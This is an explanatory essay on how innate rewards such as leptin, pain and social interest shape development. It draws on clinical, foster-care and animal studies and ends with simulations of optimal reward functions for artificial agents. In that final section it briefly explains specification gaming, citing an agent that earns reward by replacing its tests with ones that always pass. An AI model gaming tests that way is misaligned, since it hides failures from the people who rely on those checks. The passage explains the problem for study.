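Fat cells release the hormone leptin into the blood, and it acts on the hypothalamus to reduce hunger. Leptin affects how rewarding food is, though it isn't a reward itself. A few people inherit two faulty copies of the leptin gene and make no working leptin. Paz-Filho (2016), in *The Effects of Leptin Replacement on Neural Plasticity*, counted 38 known cases.

*Effects of Recombinant Leptin Therapy in a Child with Congenital Leptin Deficiency* (Farooqi, Jebb and colleagues, 1999) describes a girl who was born at a normal weight and began to gain too much at about four months. She was always hungry and became disruptive when anyone refused her food. At nine she weighed 94.4 kg, more than three times the typical weight for her age. The researchers gave her a test meal of 1,670 kilocalories and secretly measured what she ate. She ate 1,600 kilocalories, leaving only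 foods she usually disliked, and soon asked for more.

Within seven days of starting daily leptin injections, she was eating about as much as her siblings and at the same speed. She had also stopped secretly looking for food. At her next test meal she ate 930 kilocalories, 42% less than before. Over a year she lost 16.4 kg, nearly all of it fat. Her total energy use was about the same at the end of the year as at the start, so the weight loss came mainly from eating less.

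The girl's food-seeking stopped surprisingly quickly, given that she had practised it for years. Rigoli's full rats kept pressing their lever until they had eaten while full, and the girl had perhaps twenty meals that week to learn the same thing. Leptin might also have reduced her desire for food directly, without relearning. Either way, these habits depended on a hunger that was still present, unlike the childhood habits that outlast their rewards.

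A single child might have improved because of all the attention she received. Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues provide better evidence in *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction*. They followed this girl and two younger boys for up to four years, using a larger test meal of 4,400 kilocalories because the girl had nearly finished the first one. After two months of leptin, the children ate 45% to 84% less.

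The extreme hunger later returned at times in all three children. Their parents noticed it two to four weeks before the children gained weight, and the test meals confirmed it. In one boy, a relapse coincided with antibodies that temporarily blocked the injected leptin. The doctors more than doubled the dose, and his weight fell again. Farooqi and colleagues' measurements of this boy are close to an experiment that switches the signal on, off and on again.

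| Month of treatment | State of the signal | Weight | Body fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No leptin | 41.0 kg | 23.8 kg |
| 24 | Leptin working | 32.7 kg | 11.7 kg |
| 30 | After antibodies had blocked leptin | 47.6 kg | 24.6 kg |
| 36 | After several months on a higher dose | 36.2 kg | 13.1 kg |

The boy was growing throughout, which makes his loss of fat more impressive than his loss of weight.

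### Why food becomes less attractive

Leptin seems to change how much people like food as well as how much they eat. Scientific American's *Appetite-Killing Hormone Negates Joy of Eating* describes an experiment with two leptin-deficient patients, a boy of 14 and a woman of 19. After a meal, they looked at pictures of foods ranging from cauliflower to cake and rated how much they liked each one. Their average rating was 8.9 out of 10 before treatment and 5.9 after a week of leptin. With treatment, they also distinguished more between appetising and bland foods, as other people do when they have eaten.

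Before treatment, their ratings also matched activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the dopamine reward circuit. This suggests that being full didn't lower the value their brains assigned to food. But two people aren't enough to establish what happens in the brain, and results from other scans are inconsistent. Paz-Filho reviews studies of Turkish adults in which pausing treatment increased activity in regions linked to hunger. In a 15-year-old Austrian patient, however, three days of leptin activated part of the reward system but didn't reduce activity in those hunger-linked regions. The evidence that leptin treatment changes eating is much stronger than the evidence about which brain regions are responsible.

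Advice and willpower do little to make up for missing leptin. *Management of Childhood Obesity* reports that patients have not responded to weight-loss programmes or psychotherapy. O’Meara Novoa, Reyes Cajicá and colleagues (2025), in *Response to long-term pharmacological management of metreleptin in a patient*, describe a Colombian woman who kept gaining weight as a child despite diet and exercise. At 16 she had surgery to make her stomach smaller. Her weight fell from 120 kg to 100 kg, then rose to 141 kg over five years. She started taking replacement leptin at 154 kg and weighed 64 kg about four years later.

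*One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* (Yupanqui-Lozno, Huertas-Quintero and colleagues, 2025) reports on what appears to be the same woman and her younger sister, so the results aren't fully independent. In a year, one sister lost 48 kg and the other 26 kg. Their weight is more reliable evidence than their food records, which show both sisters eating less than 1,600 kilocalories a day before treatment. That is hard to believe of two extremely hungry women who each weighed over 130 kg.

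### Growing up without pain

Pain is the punishment that most obviously teaches children to protect their bodies. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006), Cox and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt any pain. All had mutations in SCN9A, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerve cells need to send signals. The children could still feel touch, pressure, warmth and cold, and their intelligence seemed normal.

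All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting them in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. They had frequent cuts and bruises. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which adults discovered only later, when the child was limping or not using a limb.

A parent can scold an infant who feels no pain for chewing its fingers, but only when they see it happen. Suppose that chewing a finger is slightly soothing, with a reward of 0.2. Pain worth −2 would bring the total for each bite to −1.8, and the infant would soon stop. For an infant without pain, a scolding might be worth −1, but if the parent notices only one bite in ten, the average reward per bite is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so chewing is still rewarding. An infant is also too young to understand an explanation of why it should stop.

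Older children who cannot feel pain can still learn a great deal about it from other people. Some of those whom Cox and colleagues examined knew which events ought to hurt, and acted as if they were in pain after football tackles. This knowledge should help with a recognisable danger such as a hot stove. It is less useful for a small stone in a shoe, or for a sprained ankle that needs a week's rest, because the child has to notice the problem before applying the knowledge.

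Knowing what is dangerous also doesn't guarantee that someone will avoid it. The researchers first learned of the condition through a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for street audiences. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof while playing with friends. Boys who feel pain also take such risks, so his death doesn't prove that the missing signal caused it. But he could get an audience's attention through acts that would have caused almost anyone else immediate pain.

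The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build an artificial substitute for pain for adults who had lost feeling in their hands or feet through leprosy. As Brand and Philip Yancey recount in *The Gift of Pain*, his team attached pressure sensors that sounded a warning when the patient was risking injury. Patients often ignored the sound. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, but patients switched the device off when they wanted to finish a job. The patients had grown up with pain, so they knew what the warning meant. Pain seems to protect people partly because they can't easily turn it off.

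### Early interest in faces and later callousness

Innate social signals might matter in the same way, but the evidence is weaker. Callous-unemotional traits include a lack of guilt and a weak response to other people's distress. In *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy*, Bedford and colleagues (2015) tested whether these traits are related to how infants look at faces. At five weeks, infants followed a moving face and a moving red ball with their eyes. The researchers measured how much further each infant followed the face than the ball, then assessed callous-unemotional traits when the children were two and a half.

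Among 213 children, those with a weaker preference for the face tended to have more callous-unemotional traits (p = 0.001). In a simple analysis of that many children, this p-value would mean that the preference explained about 5% of the variation in the traits, so the test would be of little use for predicting how a particular infant will turn out. The 5% figure is rough because the researchers weighted the sample and adjusted for other differences between the families.

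The study doesn't show that looking less at faces makes a child callous, because an inherited difference in the brain could cause both. It's also unclear whether the infants found the face rewarding. In girls, but not in boys, having a more sensitive mother predicted fewer callous-unemotional traits. This suggests that other experiences matter too, but it is again only a correlation. The traits were measured at two and a half, and they can still change a lot after that age.

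### Autism and social motivation

Autism involves differences in social interaction and communication, along with focused interests, repetitive behaviour and unusual responses to sights, sounds and touch. According to the social motivation hypothesis, some of these differences begin with a weaker drive to engage with people. Stallworthy, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language*, define this drive as a tendency to turn towards people, enjoy their company, seek it out and try to prolong it. An infant who finds people less rewarding would spend less time with them and have fewer chances to learn from them, so a small early difference could grow into a large one.

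Stallworthy and colleagues tested part of this chain in 741 infants, 515 of whom had an autistic older sibling. They combined parents' answers to many questions into a score for social motivation at 6 and 12 months. Infants whose scores rose more between those ages tended to do more to draw other people's attention to objects at 12 to 15 months. Children who did this more had better language at age two, but social motivation had no link with language apart from this indirect one.

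These results fit the hypothesis, but parents can report only what an infant does. The researchers considered, for example, whether the infant waved goodbye. An infant might not wave because it doesn't care that someone is leaving, or because it finds the movement difficult. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* (Dawson, Rieder and Johnson, 2023) reports that infants later diagnosed with autism already show differences in movement by six months. A score based on behaviour can therefore be low even when the reward is intact.

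The hypothesis would have strong support if infants later diagnosed with autism showed little interest in people from the start. A 2013 study by Warren Jones and Ami Klin tracked infants' eye movements from two months of age as they watched videos of a caregiver. Its main analysis included only eleven boys who were later diagnosed. At two months, these boys looked at the eyes at least as much as other infants did. Their attention to the eyes then declined, and by two years it was well below that of the others.

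In *From early markers to neuro-developmental mechanisms of autism*, Gliga, Jones and colleagues (2014) found little evidence that infants later diagnosed with autism show reduced social interest in the first months. At six months, these infants reacted typically in the still-face procedure, where infants' efforts to win back an adult's attention are among the better signs that they want interaction. Their mothers also reported typical amounts of smiling at that age, though the questionnaire didn't separate smiles at people from other smiles.

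More recent evidence makes the timing less clear. Dawson and colleagues cite studies that found less attention to faces by six to eight months and less positive emotion during interaction by six months. One study found a weaker preference for faces in newborns with a family history of autism, but most such children don't become autistic, so the study can't show whether the ones who become autistic differ from birth. The evidence favours a gradual change during the first year over a missing social signal at birth.

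### Other reasons to look away

Infants may look at people less even if they find them just as rewarding. Dawson and colleagues describe one-year-olds, later diagnosed with autism, who kept staring at a toy after picking it up. They were slower to shift their attention from it, so they were less likely to look up at the adult.

Infants and toddlers later diagnosed with autism look at people more in some situations than in others. In one study, they differed most from other children in how much they looked at faces when the adult was talking or tickling, and less when the adult was singing or playing with a toy. In another, toddlers looked at faces more when the interaction was more predictable. If their only difference were a weak reward for faces, predictability shouldn't matter so much. Some may find people interesting but hard to predict, or find certain kinds of contact overwhelming.

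*Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* (2018), by Clements and colleagues, combined 13 brain-imaging studies. In autistic people, parts of the reward system responded less than usual to both social and nonsocial rewards, but more than usual to their own focused interests. The participants were well past infancy, so the differences could be a result of their experience as well as a cause of it.

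Gliga and colleagues cite an experiment in which autistic children put as much effort as other children into seeing faces on a computer. This effort, like newborns' sucking to hear a voice, is better evidence of reward than looking. But a picture on a screen is much less demanding than a conversation, so the children might have enjoyed the faces and still found real encounters hard.

Autistic people's own accounts support the same conclusion. Matsushima, Izumi and Vallortigara note in *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* (2024) that autistic adults often report unpleasant feelings when someone looks them in the eye. For these people, the sight of eyes may produce a strong negative signal instead of a weak positive one. Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar, in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* (2019), collected accounts from autistic people who wanted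 company but avoided eye contact, some because it made listening harder. Adults can't tell us what they felt at two months, and the people who write about their experiences aren't a random sample. But their accounts are good evidence against inferring a lack of interest from a lack of eye contact.

The social motivation hypothesis therefore looks doubtful as a general explanation of autism. A weaker social reward may still contribute in some children, since autism probably develops in more than one way. To find such children, researchers would need to measure how hard infants work for social and nonsocial rewards and follow them until they are old enough to be diagnosed.

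### Altering a chick's interest in faces

Researchers can alter early social preferences in chicks. Matsushima and colleagues review experiments with valproate, an epilepsy drug associated with a higher rate of autism in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Chicks exposed to it late in their development in the egg had a much weaker preference for faces after hatching. They had never seen a face, so a difference in experience with faces can't explain the result.

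Chicks are better suited to this experiment than mice and rats, because rodents show no comparable preference for faces at birth. The experiment shows that exposure to a chemical before hatching can alter a predisposition. It doesn't show that the chicks are autistic, or that a weak preference for faces causes autism in people. Valproate affects much of the developing brain, and the human evidence on early interest in faces is mixed.

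Researchers can also use chicks to study how a weaker predisposition affects later learning. Newly hatched chicks slightly prefer moving dots that trace the motion of a walking animal, and chicks with a stronger preference imprint more strongly on what they see. Seeing any movement, even dots moving at random, strengthens the preference. It does so partly by increasing the supply of active thyroid hormone to the brain, which also prolongs the sensitive period for imprinting. This suggests that a chick with a weaker predisposition could still become attached to something, but would be less likely to become attached to a hen.

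### Which signals have substitutes?

The three leptin-deficient children whom Farooqi and colleagues treated had reportedly lost their appetite during infections, as children usually do, even before they received any leptin. The brain can therefore reduce eating without leptin, but evidently doesn't do so often enough to control weight.

When one signal that reduces hunger is faulty, a drug that imitates another can sometimes help, and this seems to work better than instructions to resist hunger. People with a faulty MC4R gene lack a working receptor that helps to pass on leptin's effect in the brain. In a 16-week study cited in *Exploring the therapeutic potential of precision medicine in rare genetic obesity disorders*, they lost 6.8 kg on average while taking liraglutide, which imitates a different fullness hormone, compared with 6.1 kg for people without the fault. In contrast, children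 with MC4R faults who took part in a programme of exercise and advice lost weight at first but had difficulty keeping it off.

Eating the right amount and avoiding injury both require a signal that works every day. Another person can supply some of the missing information, but can't be there for every mouthful or step. Social learning probably depends less on any single signal, because infants can learn from voices, touch and prompt replies as well as from faces, and what they have learned stays useful afterwards. These substitutes are imperfect, however. Gliga and colleagues note that blind and deaf children, who miss one channel of social experience, can have difficulty interacting with others and understanding what they are thinking.

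Caregivers can also adapt to an infant who responds differently. Dawson and colleagues review two trials of a programme that used video to help caregivers notice and respond to their infant's signals. In the first, with 9-month-old siblings of autistic children, 4 of the 27 children in the programme later received an autism diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 26 others. In the second, with 12-month-olds who showed early signs of autism, 3 of the 45 children in the programme were later diagnosed, compared with 9 of the 44 others. Across both trials, 10% of children in the programme and 16% of the others were diagnosed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dawson and colleagues would judge such programmes mainly by the child's well-being and by how well the surroundings suit the child, which a count of diagnoses doesn't measure.

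## What happens when the signals are intact but the surroundings are unusual?

An innate reward can work normally and still attach an animal to the wrong thing, as when a chick imprints on a red box. A chick's genes specify only part of what it should value, and another part comes from its nest, which nearly always contains its mother.

If human infants' rewards also depend on the surroundings in which natural selection shaped them, changing the surroundings should change what infants come to value. Restoring the usual surroundings should help, at least if it happens early enough. Losing one source of experience should do less harm when infants can learn the same thing in another way. These predictions are hard to test cleanly, because bad surroundings can also damage the circuits that produce a reward or learn from it.

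### The Bucharest trial

Children in institutions have no stable caregiver and spend far less time with adults than children in families do. They tend to develop poorly, but simply comparing the two groups can't show why, because parents who give up a child may differ from other parents in health, income or genes.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children at random. In 2001, its researchers recruited 136 children aged about 6 to 30 months from the city's six institutions for young children, excluding those with serious medical conditions. They drew slips of paper from a hat to assign half the children to foster families and half to care as usual. Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the researchers set up their own network of 56 families and encouraged the foster parents to commit to the children.

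The researchers didn't keep anyone in an institution. By the age of 18, all but 13 of the children assigned to usual care had moved to a family, and more than half of the foster children had left their original foster home. The later results therefore mostly compare moving to a family early with moving to one later, which probably makes foster care look less effective than it was.

Even so, a difference in IQ lasted. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the participants' IQs at 18. Those assigned to foster care averaged 73.5, compared with 64.7 for usual care and 94.8 for Romanians who had never lived in an institution. Foster care closed less than a third of the gap between the other two groups. Some of the remaining gap may have other causes, such as poor care during pregnancy.

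The foster parents were trained in caring for the child and had no programme for raising IQ. In one statistical analysis, better caregiving in early childhood accounted for 49% of foster care's effect on IQ. In a separate analysis, secure attachment at three and a half, meaning that the child used a caregiver as a safe place to return to when upset, accounted for 71%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Children were assigned to foster care at random, but the quality of their care wasn't random, and Humphreys and colleagues couldn't rule out that better food or schools explained part of the effect.

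The effect on attachment is harder to find in adolescence. In *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (Hare, Psouni and colleagues, 2025), 16-year-olds made up stories from lists of words, such as one about a child who has to tell a parent about a bad maths test. Coders gave higher scores, up to 7, to stories in which somebody noticed the child's distress and helped. The foster care group averaged 3.79 and the usual care group 3.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adolescents who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15.

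The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 predicted these stories better than care before age five did. Children may revise what they expect from people when their circumstances change. However, the researchers measured the earliest care from films and the later care from staff members' overall impressions, so later care might have been the better predictor only because it was measured better.

### Responses to reward and to distress

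The trial also provides direct evidence that early surroundings affect how children respond to rewards. In *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018) had the children play a computer game at age 12. Before each turn, the game showed whether a successful response would earn zero, one, two or four stars. Children were generally more accurate when they could earn stars. Accuracy increased less from zero-star to four-star turns among children assigned to usual care than among the foster children (p = 0.009). The foster children did about as well as children who had always lived in families.

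Sheridan and colleagues suggest two explanations. Caregivers supply most of an infant's early rewards, including food, closeness and affection, so a child in an institution may have received fewer rewards. Or the rewards may have come at times unrelated to what the child did. An infant who gets a bottle at noon whether or not it cries has little chance to learn that crying brings milk, even if it enjoys the milk as much as other infants do. The second explanation fits the babbling experiments, in which the timing of a mother's smile mattered, but the trial can't separate the two explanations.

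The study also can't show that the children's innate rewards were weaker, because stars are worth something only to a child who has learned to value them. The children assigned to usual care were also worse at learning a repeated sequence of key presses, which suggests a wider difficulty with learning. Their surroundings seem to have changed how well they learned from reward, and possibly the reward itself.

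Early care may also affect concern for other people. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reviews a follow-up at age 12 in which average scores for callous traits did not differ clearly between children in foster care and children in usual care. But children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for high levels of these traits. Among boys, the way caregivers had responded to the child's distress at three and a half partly explained the effect of foster care, while caregivers' warmth did not. A boy who is comforted when he cries may learn that distress calls for a response, although the analysis doesn't show what the boys learned.

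### Does it matter how early the child moves?

Humphreys and colleagues found that each month's delay in moving to foster care was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at age 18. The result was borderline significant (p = 0.050), and the age at which each child moved was not randomly assigned. Across the trial's other measures, the advantage of an earlier move was clear in early childhood but faded by adolescence. By then, children who had stayed with their original foster family were doing better than those who had moved again. All the foster children had moved by 33 months of age, so the trial provides little evidence about later moves.

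British families adopted many Romanian children in the early 1990s, and the English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while those who had spent longer had more problems at every age.

This looks like a sensitive period, but *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that it is hard to separate the timing of deprivation from its length. A child who entered an institution at birth and left at age two was both older at adoption and deprived for longer than one who left at three months. Researchers would need to compare children who spent the same length of time in institutions at different ages.

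Family care doesn't improve every outcome. In *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026) examined 139 of the Bucharest participants at about age 22, including some who had never lived in an institution. Those assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those assigned to usual care, although the researchers had expected them to be healthier. The foster care group also showed signs of more metabolic syndrome, a set of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

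Mens and colleagues suggest that this may be a delayed form of catch-up growth, the rapid growth that often follows a period of deprivation. Gaining weight quickly helps a child who may go hungry again, but it is less useful to a child who now has plenty of food. The study didn't measure appetite or eating, so it can't show whether the children's hunger signals were responsible.

### Friendliness towards strangers

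Some children who have lived in institutions approach unfamiliar adults without hesitation and may wander off with them. Psychiatrists diagnose severe cases as disinhibited social engagement disorder. An ordinary social drive may produce this behavior when a child has no stable caregiver to prefer.

Suppose a friendly response is worth 1 to an infant. In a family, the mother responds to eight of every ten approaches and a stranger to two, so the infant learns to value approaching the mother at 0.8 and a stranger at 0.2. An infant with the same intact reward, raised in an institution where a dozen busy adults each respond to two approaches in ten, learns to value approaching every adult at 0.2. This infant still gains something by approaching people, but has no reason to prefer one adult to another.

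The Bucharest trial supports part of this explanation. Foster care reduced the symptoms of this disorder, and the effect was among the largest in the trial. But *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* reports that indiscriminate friendliness was one of the effects of early deprivation that persisted into young adulthood in the British adoptees, long after they had joined their new families. If friendliness were only a matter of learned values, it should disappear once a child has parents who respond reliably.

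A sensitive period for learning to prefer particular people would explain why the friendliness to strangers lasts. A broader change in the brain might also explain it, since the friendliness often occurs together with autism-like behaviour, ADHD and a low IQ. A child who has trouble stopping any impulse will also have trouble stopping the impulse to greet a stranger. Adoptees who received psychological treatment or special educational support tended to improve more in all these respects, however long they had been in an institution. This help was not randomly assigned, but the result is a reason not to treat the effects as permanent.

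### Learning to approach a source of pain

An infant with a harmful parent has somebody to attach to, but the attachment may put it in danger. The neuroscientist Regina Sullivan has studied this problem in rats, whose pups are born blind and find their mother by smell. In the basic experiment, a young pup receives a mild electric shock while smelling an unfamiliar odour. The pup learns to approach the odour, whereas an adult rat would learn to avoid it.

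*Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* explains that rat pups also come to like an odour paired with tail pinches. They like it about as much as one paired with stroking, milk or warmth, and respond to it as they do to their mother's natural smell. Mothers routinely step on their pups or handle them roughly when entering and leaving the nest, and the review suggests that this response stops pups from learning to avoid their mother.

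Ordinary reinforcement learning could be fatal to a pup here. Suppose the mother's smell comes with milk worth 1 three times out of four and with trampling worth −4 the fourth time. The average is −0.25, so a pup that learned from both would start to avoid its only source of food. It couldn't learn from this mistake, because a pup that strays from the nest soon dies. Such deaths can still shape how later generations learn, through natural selection.

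*Early Life Trauma and Attachment* places the sensitive period for this learning in the first nine days after birth, when the pup's stress-hormone system responds only weakly. In the transitional period that follows, a pup shocked while alone learns to avoid the odour, but one shocked with its mother nearby still learns to approach it. Her presence keeps the stress hormone low. By this age the pup is beginning to leave the nest and needs to learn about danger outside, and its mother's presence roughly indicates whether it is still in the nest.

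Tottenham and colleagues (2019), in *Parental presence switches avoidance to attraction learning in children*, looked for a similar effect in preschool children. The children learned to associate a shape with an unpleasant noise, either alone or with a parent present. They disliked the noise in both cases. Later, those who had learned alone tended to avoid the shape, while those who had learned with their parent tended to approach it. The effect was strongest in children with low levels of cortisol, the main human stress hormone, which fits the findings in rats.

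"Attach to whoever is there" is usually a good rule for an infant. The adult who is there is nearly always a parent, and for most of evolutionary history an infant with a rough parent was still much better off than an infant with none. The rule fails when a caregiver is dangerous and somebody better is available, because an infant following it can't compare a violent father with a willing grandmother, as a court can.

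Applying these experiments to abused children is a large step. In the human experiment, the parent did not cause the noise, and the noise did no harm. An abusive parent usually also feeds and comforts the child, so ordinary learned value could explain much of the attachment. The rats' protection against learning to avoid their mother also has limits, since the roughly handled pups that Opendak and colleagues studied spent much less time near their mothers.

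### Sweetness when sugar is plentiful

Infants find sweetness rewarding, but the food around almost all of them has changed. For most of human history, sweet food meant milk, ripe fruit or a little honey, so wanting more of it was rarely a mistake for an infant. *Early-life sugar rationing, brain aging, and long-term neurodegenerative and psychiatric health outcomes* reports that many commercial baby foods now get a substantial share of their calories from added sugar, and that pregnant and breastfeeding women eat more than three times the recommended amount of added sugar.

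Britain rationed sugar from January 1940 to September 1953, which created a natural experiment. *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* reports an allowance of about 8 ounces of sugar a week and 12 ounces of sweets a month. In 2024, Gracner, Boone and Gertler compared people conceived shortly before and after rationing ended. Those whose first thousand days after conception fell under rationing had about a 35% lower risk of type 2 diabetes in later life and a 20% lower risk of high blood pressure.

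The comparison is imperfect because the government relaxed rationing in stages and other parts of people's diets changed too. Cirillo (2026), in *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, criticises a later study that used the same change to explain cancer rates, and most of the criticisms apply more widely. Average household sugar intake had already risen from about 41 grams a day in early 1953 to 63 grams by the third quarter, and it then rose to about 72 grams. People also ate 12.6% more fat and 8.8% more fruit and vegetables in the year after rationing officially ended than in the year before.

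The studies also assumed that rationing kept sugar away from infants. Cirillo found a government document listing sugar and sweets among the rations in a baby's ration book, though at first these were meant for the mother. The government's dried milk for children under two needed one and a half teaspoons of sugar per feed. The evidence still suggests that growing up under the rationing system protected people's health, but it is weaker evidence that eating less sugar in infancy was the reason.

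These health results don't show that early sugar makes people like sweetness more. Sugar in the womb or in infancy might affect how the body later handles glucose, causing diabetes even in someone with ordinary tastes. Or it might teach a child to prefer sweeter food, and decades of eating that food could cause the same disease. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure how sweet the two groups like their food as adults.

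The change in household intake is more informative about the reward. After more than thirteen years of rationing, people bought much more sugar as soon as they could. Rationing had limited how much sugar they ate without removing their desire for it.

### Babbling without hearing

Deaf infants don't hear their own voices or their parents' replies, yet they vocalise about as much as hearing infants do in the first year. *Cross-species parallels in babbling* adds that the few deaf infants studied closely made all the types of sound that hearing infants make in their first six months. This suggests that infants have a motive to vocalise that doesn't depend on hearing. But deaf infants produce well-formed syllables such as "ba" much later than hearing infants do, presumably because they need to hear the sounds they are aiming for.

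Some deaf infants babble with their hands. In 1991, Laura Petitto and Paula Marentette compared two deaf infants whose parents used American Sign Language with three hearing infants who had not seen sign language. The deaf infants made many more repetitive hand movements that used the basic units of signs but had no meaning. The drive to babble therefore seems to attach to whatever form of language the infant encounters, rather than specifically to the voice.

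Two infants is a very small sample, and it is difficult to decide what counts as manual babbling. *Adapting and validating the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule Version 2* reports that experts adapting the test for deaf children dropped a question about babbling, partly because they could not reliably distinguish manual babbling from gestures and early attempts at signs. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes a study of five deaf infants with signing parents and five hearing infants with no experience of sign. Infants in both groups almost never held one hand still while gesturing with the other, though many signs require this. Some features of early hand movements evidently reflect what infants can do with their hands, whatever language they see.

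Infants may not need to babble much to learn to talk. Some infants have a malformed larynx and breathe through a tube in the neck, which prevents them from vocalising. After surgery, often around the age of two, many learn to talk within a few months. They had heard speech throughout, so they could learn a good deal about language without practising it.

A deaf child's surroundings can lack the sound of speech without much harm, provided that they contain some language the child can perceive. Deaf children who see sign language from birth go through the same stages as hearing children who learn to speak, according to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*. But 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and in a survey from 2009 to 2010, only 5.8% of hearing parents in the United States said they used American Sign Language. Children who get little from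 speech and first see sign language regularly after the age of five to seven often have lasting difficulties with language, thinking and social life.

### Attachment without sight

Blind infants become attached to their parents even though they can't see faces or make eye contact. The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg, who followed a small group of blind infants in the 1960s and 1970s, described infants who smiled at their mother's voice and later protested when a stranger held them. Infants can evidently recognize a person by voice, touch and smell well enough to form an attachment.

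Sight still makes many interactions easier. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* reports that blind children learn to share attention to an object with another person, but may do so later and differently. Visually impaired infants smile less in response to other people and often turn their head or body away. *Gaze Orienting in the Social World* reports that, among 45 infants aged 9 to 12 months filmed with their mothers, the visually impaired infants directed their gaze towards their mothers less during play. Gaze is an especially poor measure of interest in an infant who sees badly, since turning an ear towards a voice may mean turning the eyes away.

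Parents can make the same mistake. If they take an infant's turned head for a lack of interest, they may respond less, which leaves the infant with fewer rewarding exchanges to learn from. A *Corrigendum* to a study of visually impaired infants and their parents notes that these infants may greet an approaching parent by moving their lips or tongue, or waving their arms and legs. A parent who knows this can respond to these movements as readily as other parents respond to a smile.

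## Can artificial agents be steered by small built-in rewards?

Researchers can't give a child different innate rewards and watch it grow up, but they can choose a simulated agent's reward, surroundings and learning method, then run thousands of lifetimes and count the results. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used such simulations to study which built-in reward function leads to the most successful life for a learning agent.

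### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues later wrote the question as a formula. With slightly simplified notation, it is:

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)], where h comes from running A(r) in an environment drawn from P

A is the agent, including its senses, memory and learning algorithm, and r is one of the reward functions it could have. P is the probability of each environment. The history h is everything the agent observes and does during its lifetime in an environment, given reward r. The fitness function F gives that history a single score, such as the number of meals eaten. E is the average score over environments and chance, and "arg max" picks the reward function with the highest average.

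The formula contains two searches. In the inner search, the agent learns during its life how to get reward in its environment. The outer search compares whole lifetimes and keeps the reward function that produced the fittest ones.

The candidate reward functions always include one that rewards only fitness, such as by giving 1 for each meal. The best reward function therefore can't do worse than this one, on average, in environments drawn from P. It can do better if the agent has limits, for example if it may die before it has learned enough or can't see what it needs. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, calls such learners bounded agents. Rewarding fitness alone would be enough for an agent with unlimited time in an unchanging world and a learning method certain to find the best behaviour.

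### A bonus for picking up a stone

Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It lives among berries, each worth 1 unit of food, and loose stones. If it holds a stone, it can crack a nut worth 10 units, but doing so shatters the stone. The agent's fitness is the total amount of food it gets.

If food is the only reward, the agent gets 1 for a berry and 0 for a stone, so it eats only berries and gets 100 units of food in 100 steps. If picking up a stone earns a reward of 2, even though stones aren't food, the agent prefers the stone to the berry and then uses it to crack a nut. In 100 steps it eats 50 nuts and gets 500 units of food.

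The same bonus fails if the nut tree is one step away. The table shows the reward that an agent already holding a stone would get for each action.

| Action | Nuts within reach | Tree one step away |
|---|---|---|
| Crack a nut | 10 | Not possible yet |
| Walk to the tree | Not needed | 0 |
| Eat a berry | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the stone for another | 2 | 2 |

With the tree one step away, the agent swaps stones for the rest of its life and eats nothing, so it does worse than it would have without the bonus.

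Foresight would help here, because picking up a stone, walking to the tree, cracking a nut and walking back earns 12 in four steps, or 3 a step, while swapping earns 2 a step. But if the bonus were 4, the round trip would earn 3.5 a step and swapping would earn 4, so even an agent with perfect foresight would collect stones. This is specification gaming. *Reward Function Design* also describes a programming example, in which an agent rewarded for code that passes its tests can collect the reward by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

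### Water, boxes and worms

Singh, Lewis and Barto found a similarly narrow margin by trying 3,240 reward functions in a small grid world. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied between lifetimes. Only eating increased fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. After it drank, its thirst returned with a 10% probability at each step.

The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a small penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, agents with this reward ate more than agents with any reward based on eating alone. Only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 gave this advantage. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

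In a second world, the agent had to find a closed box, open it and eat at the very next step, before the food escaped. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best ones made a half-opened box more rewarding than most other situations in which the agent was hungry. The advantage of this extra reward was clearest when the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Agents with the extra reward spent that time opening boxes, which looked like play, and were ready when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning when the food appeared. Here too, some reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time and eat less.

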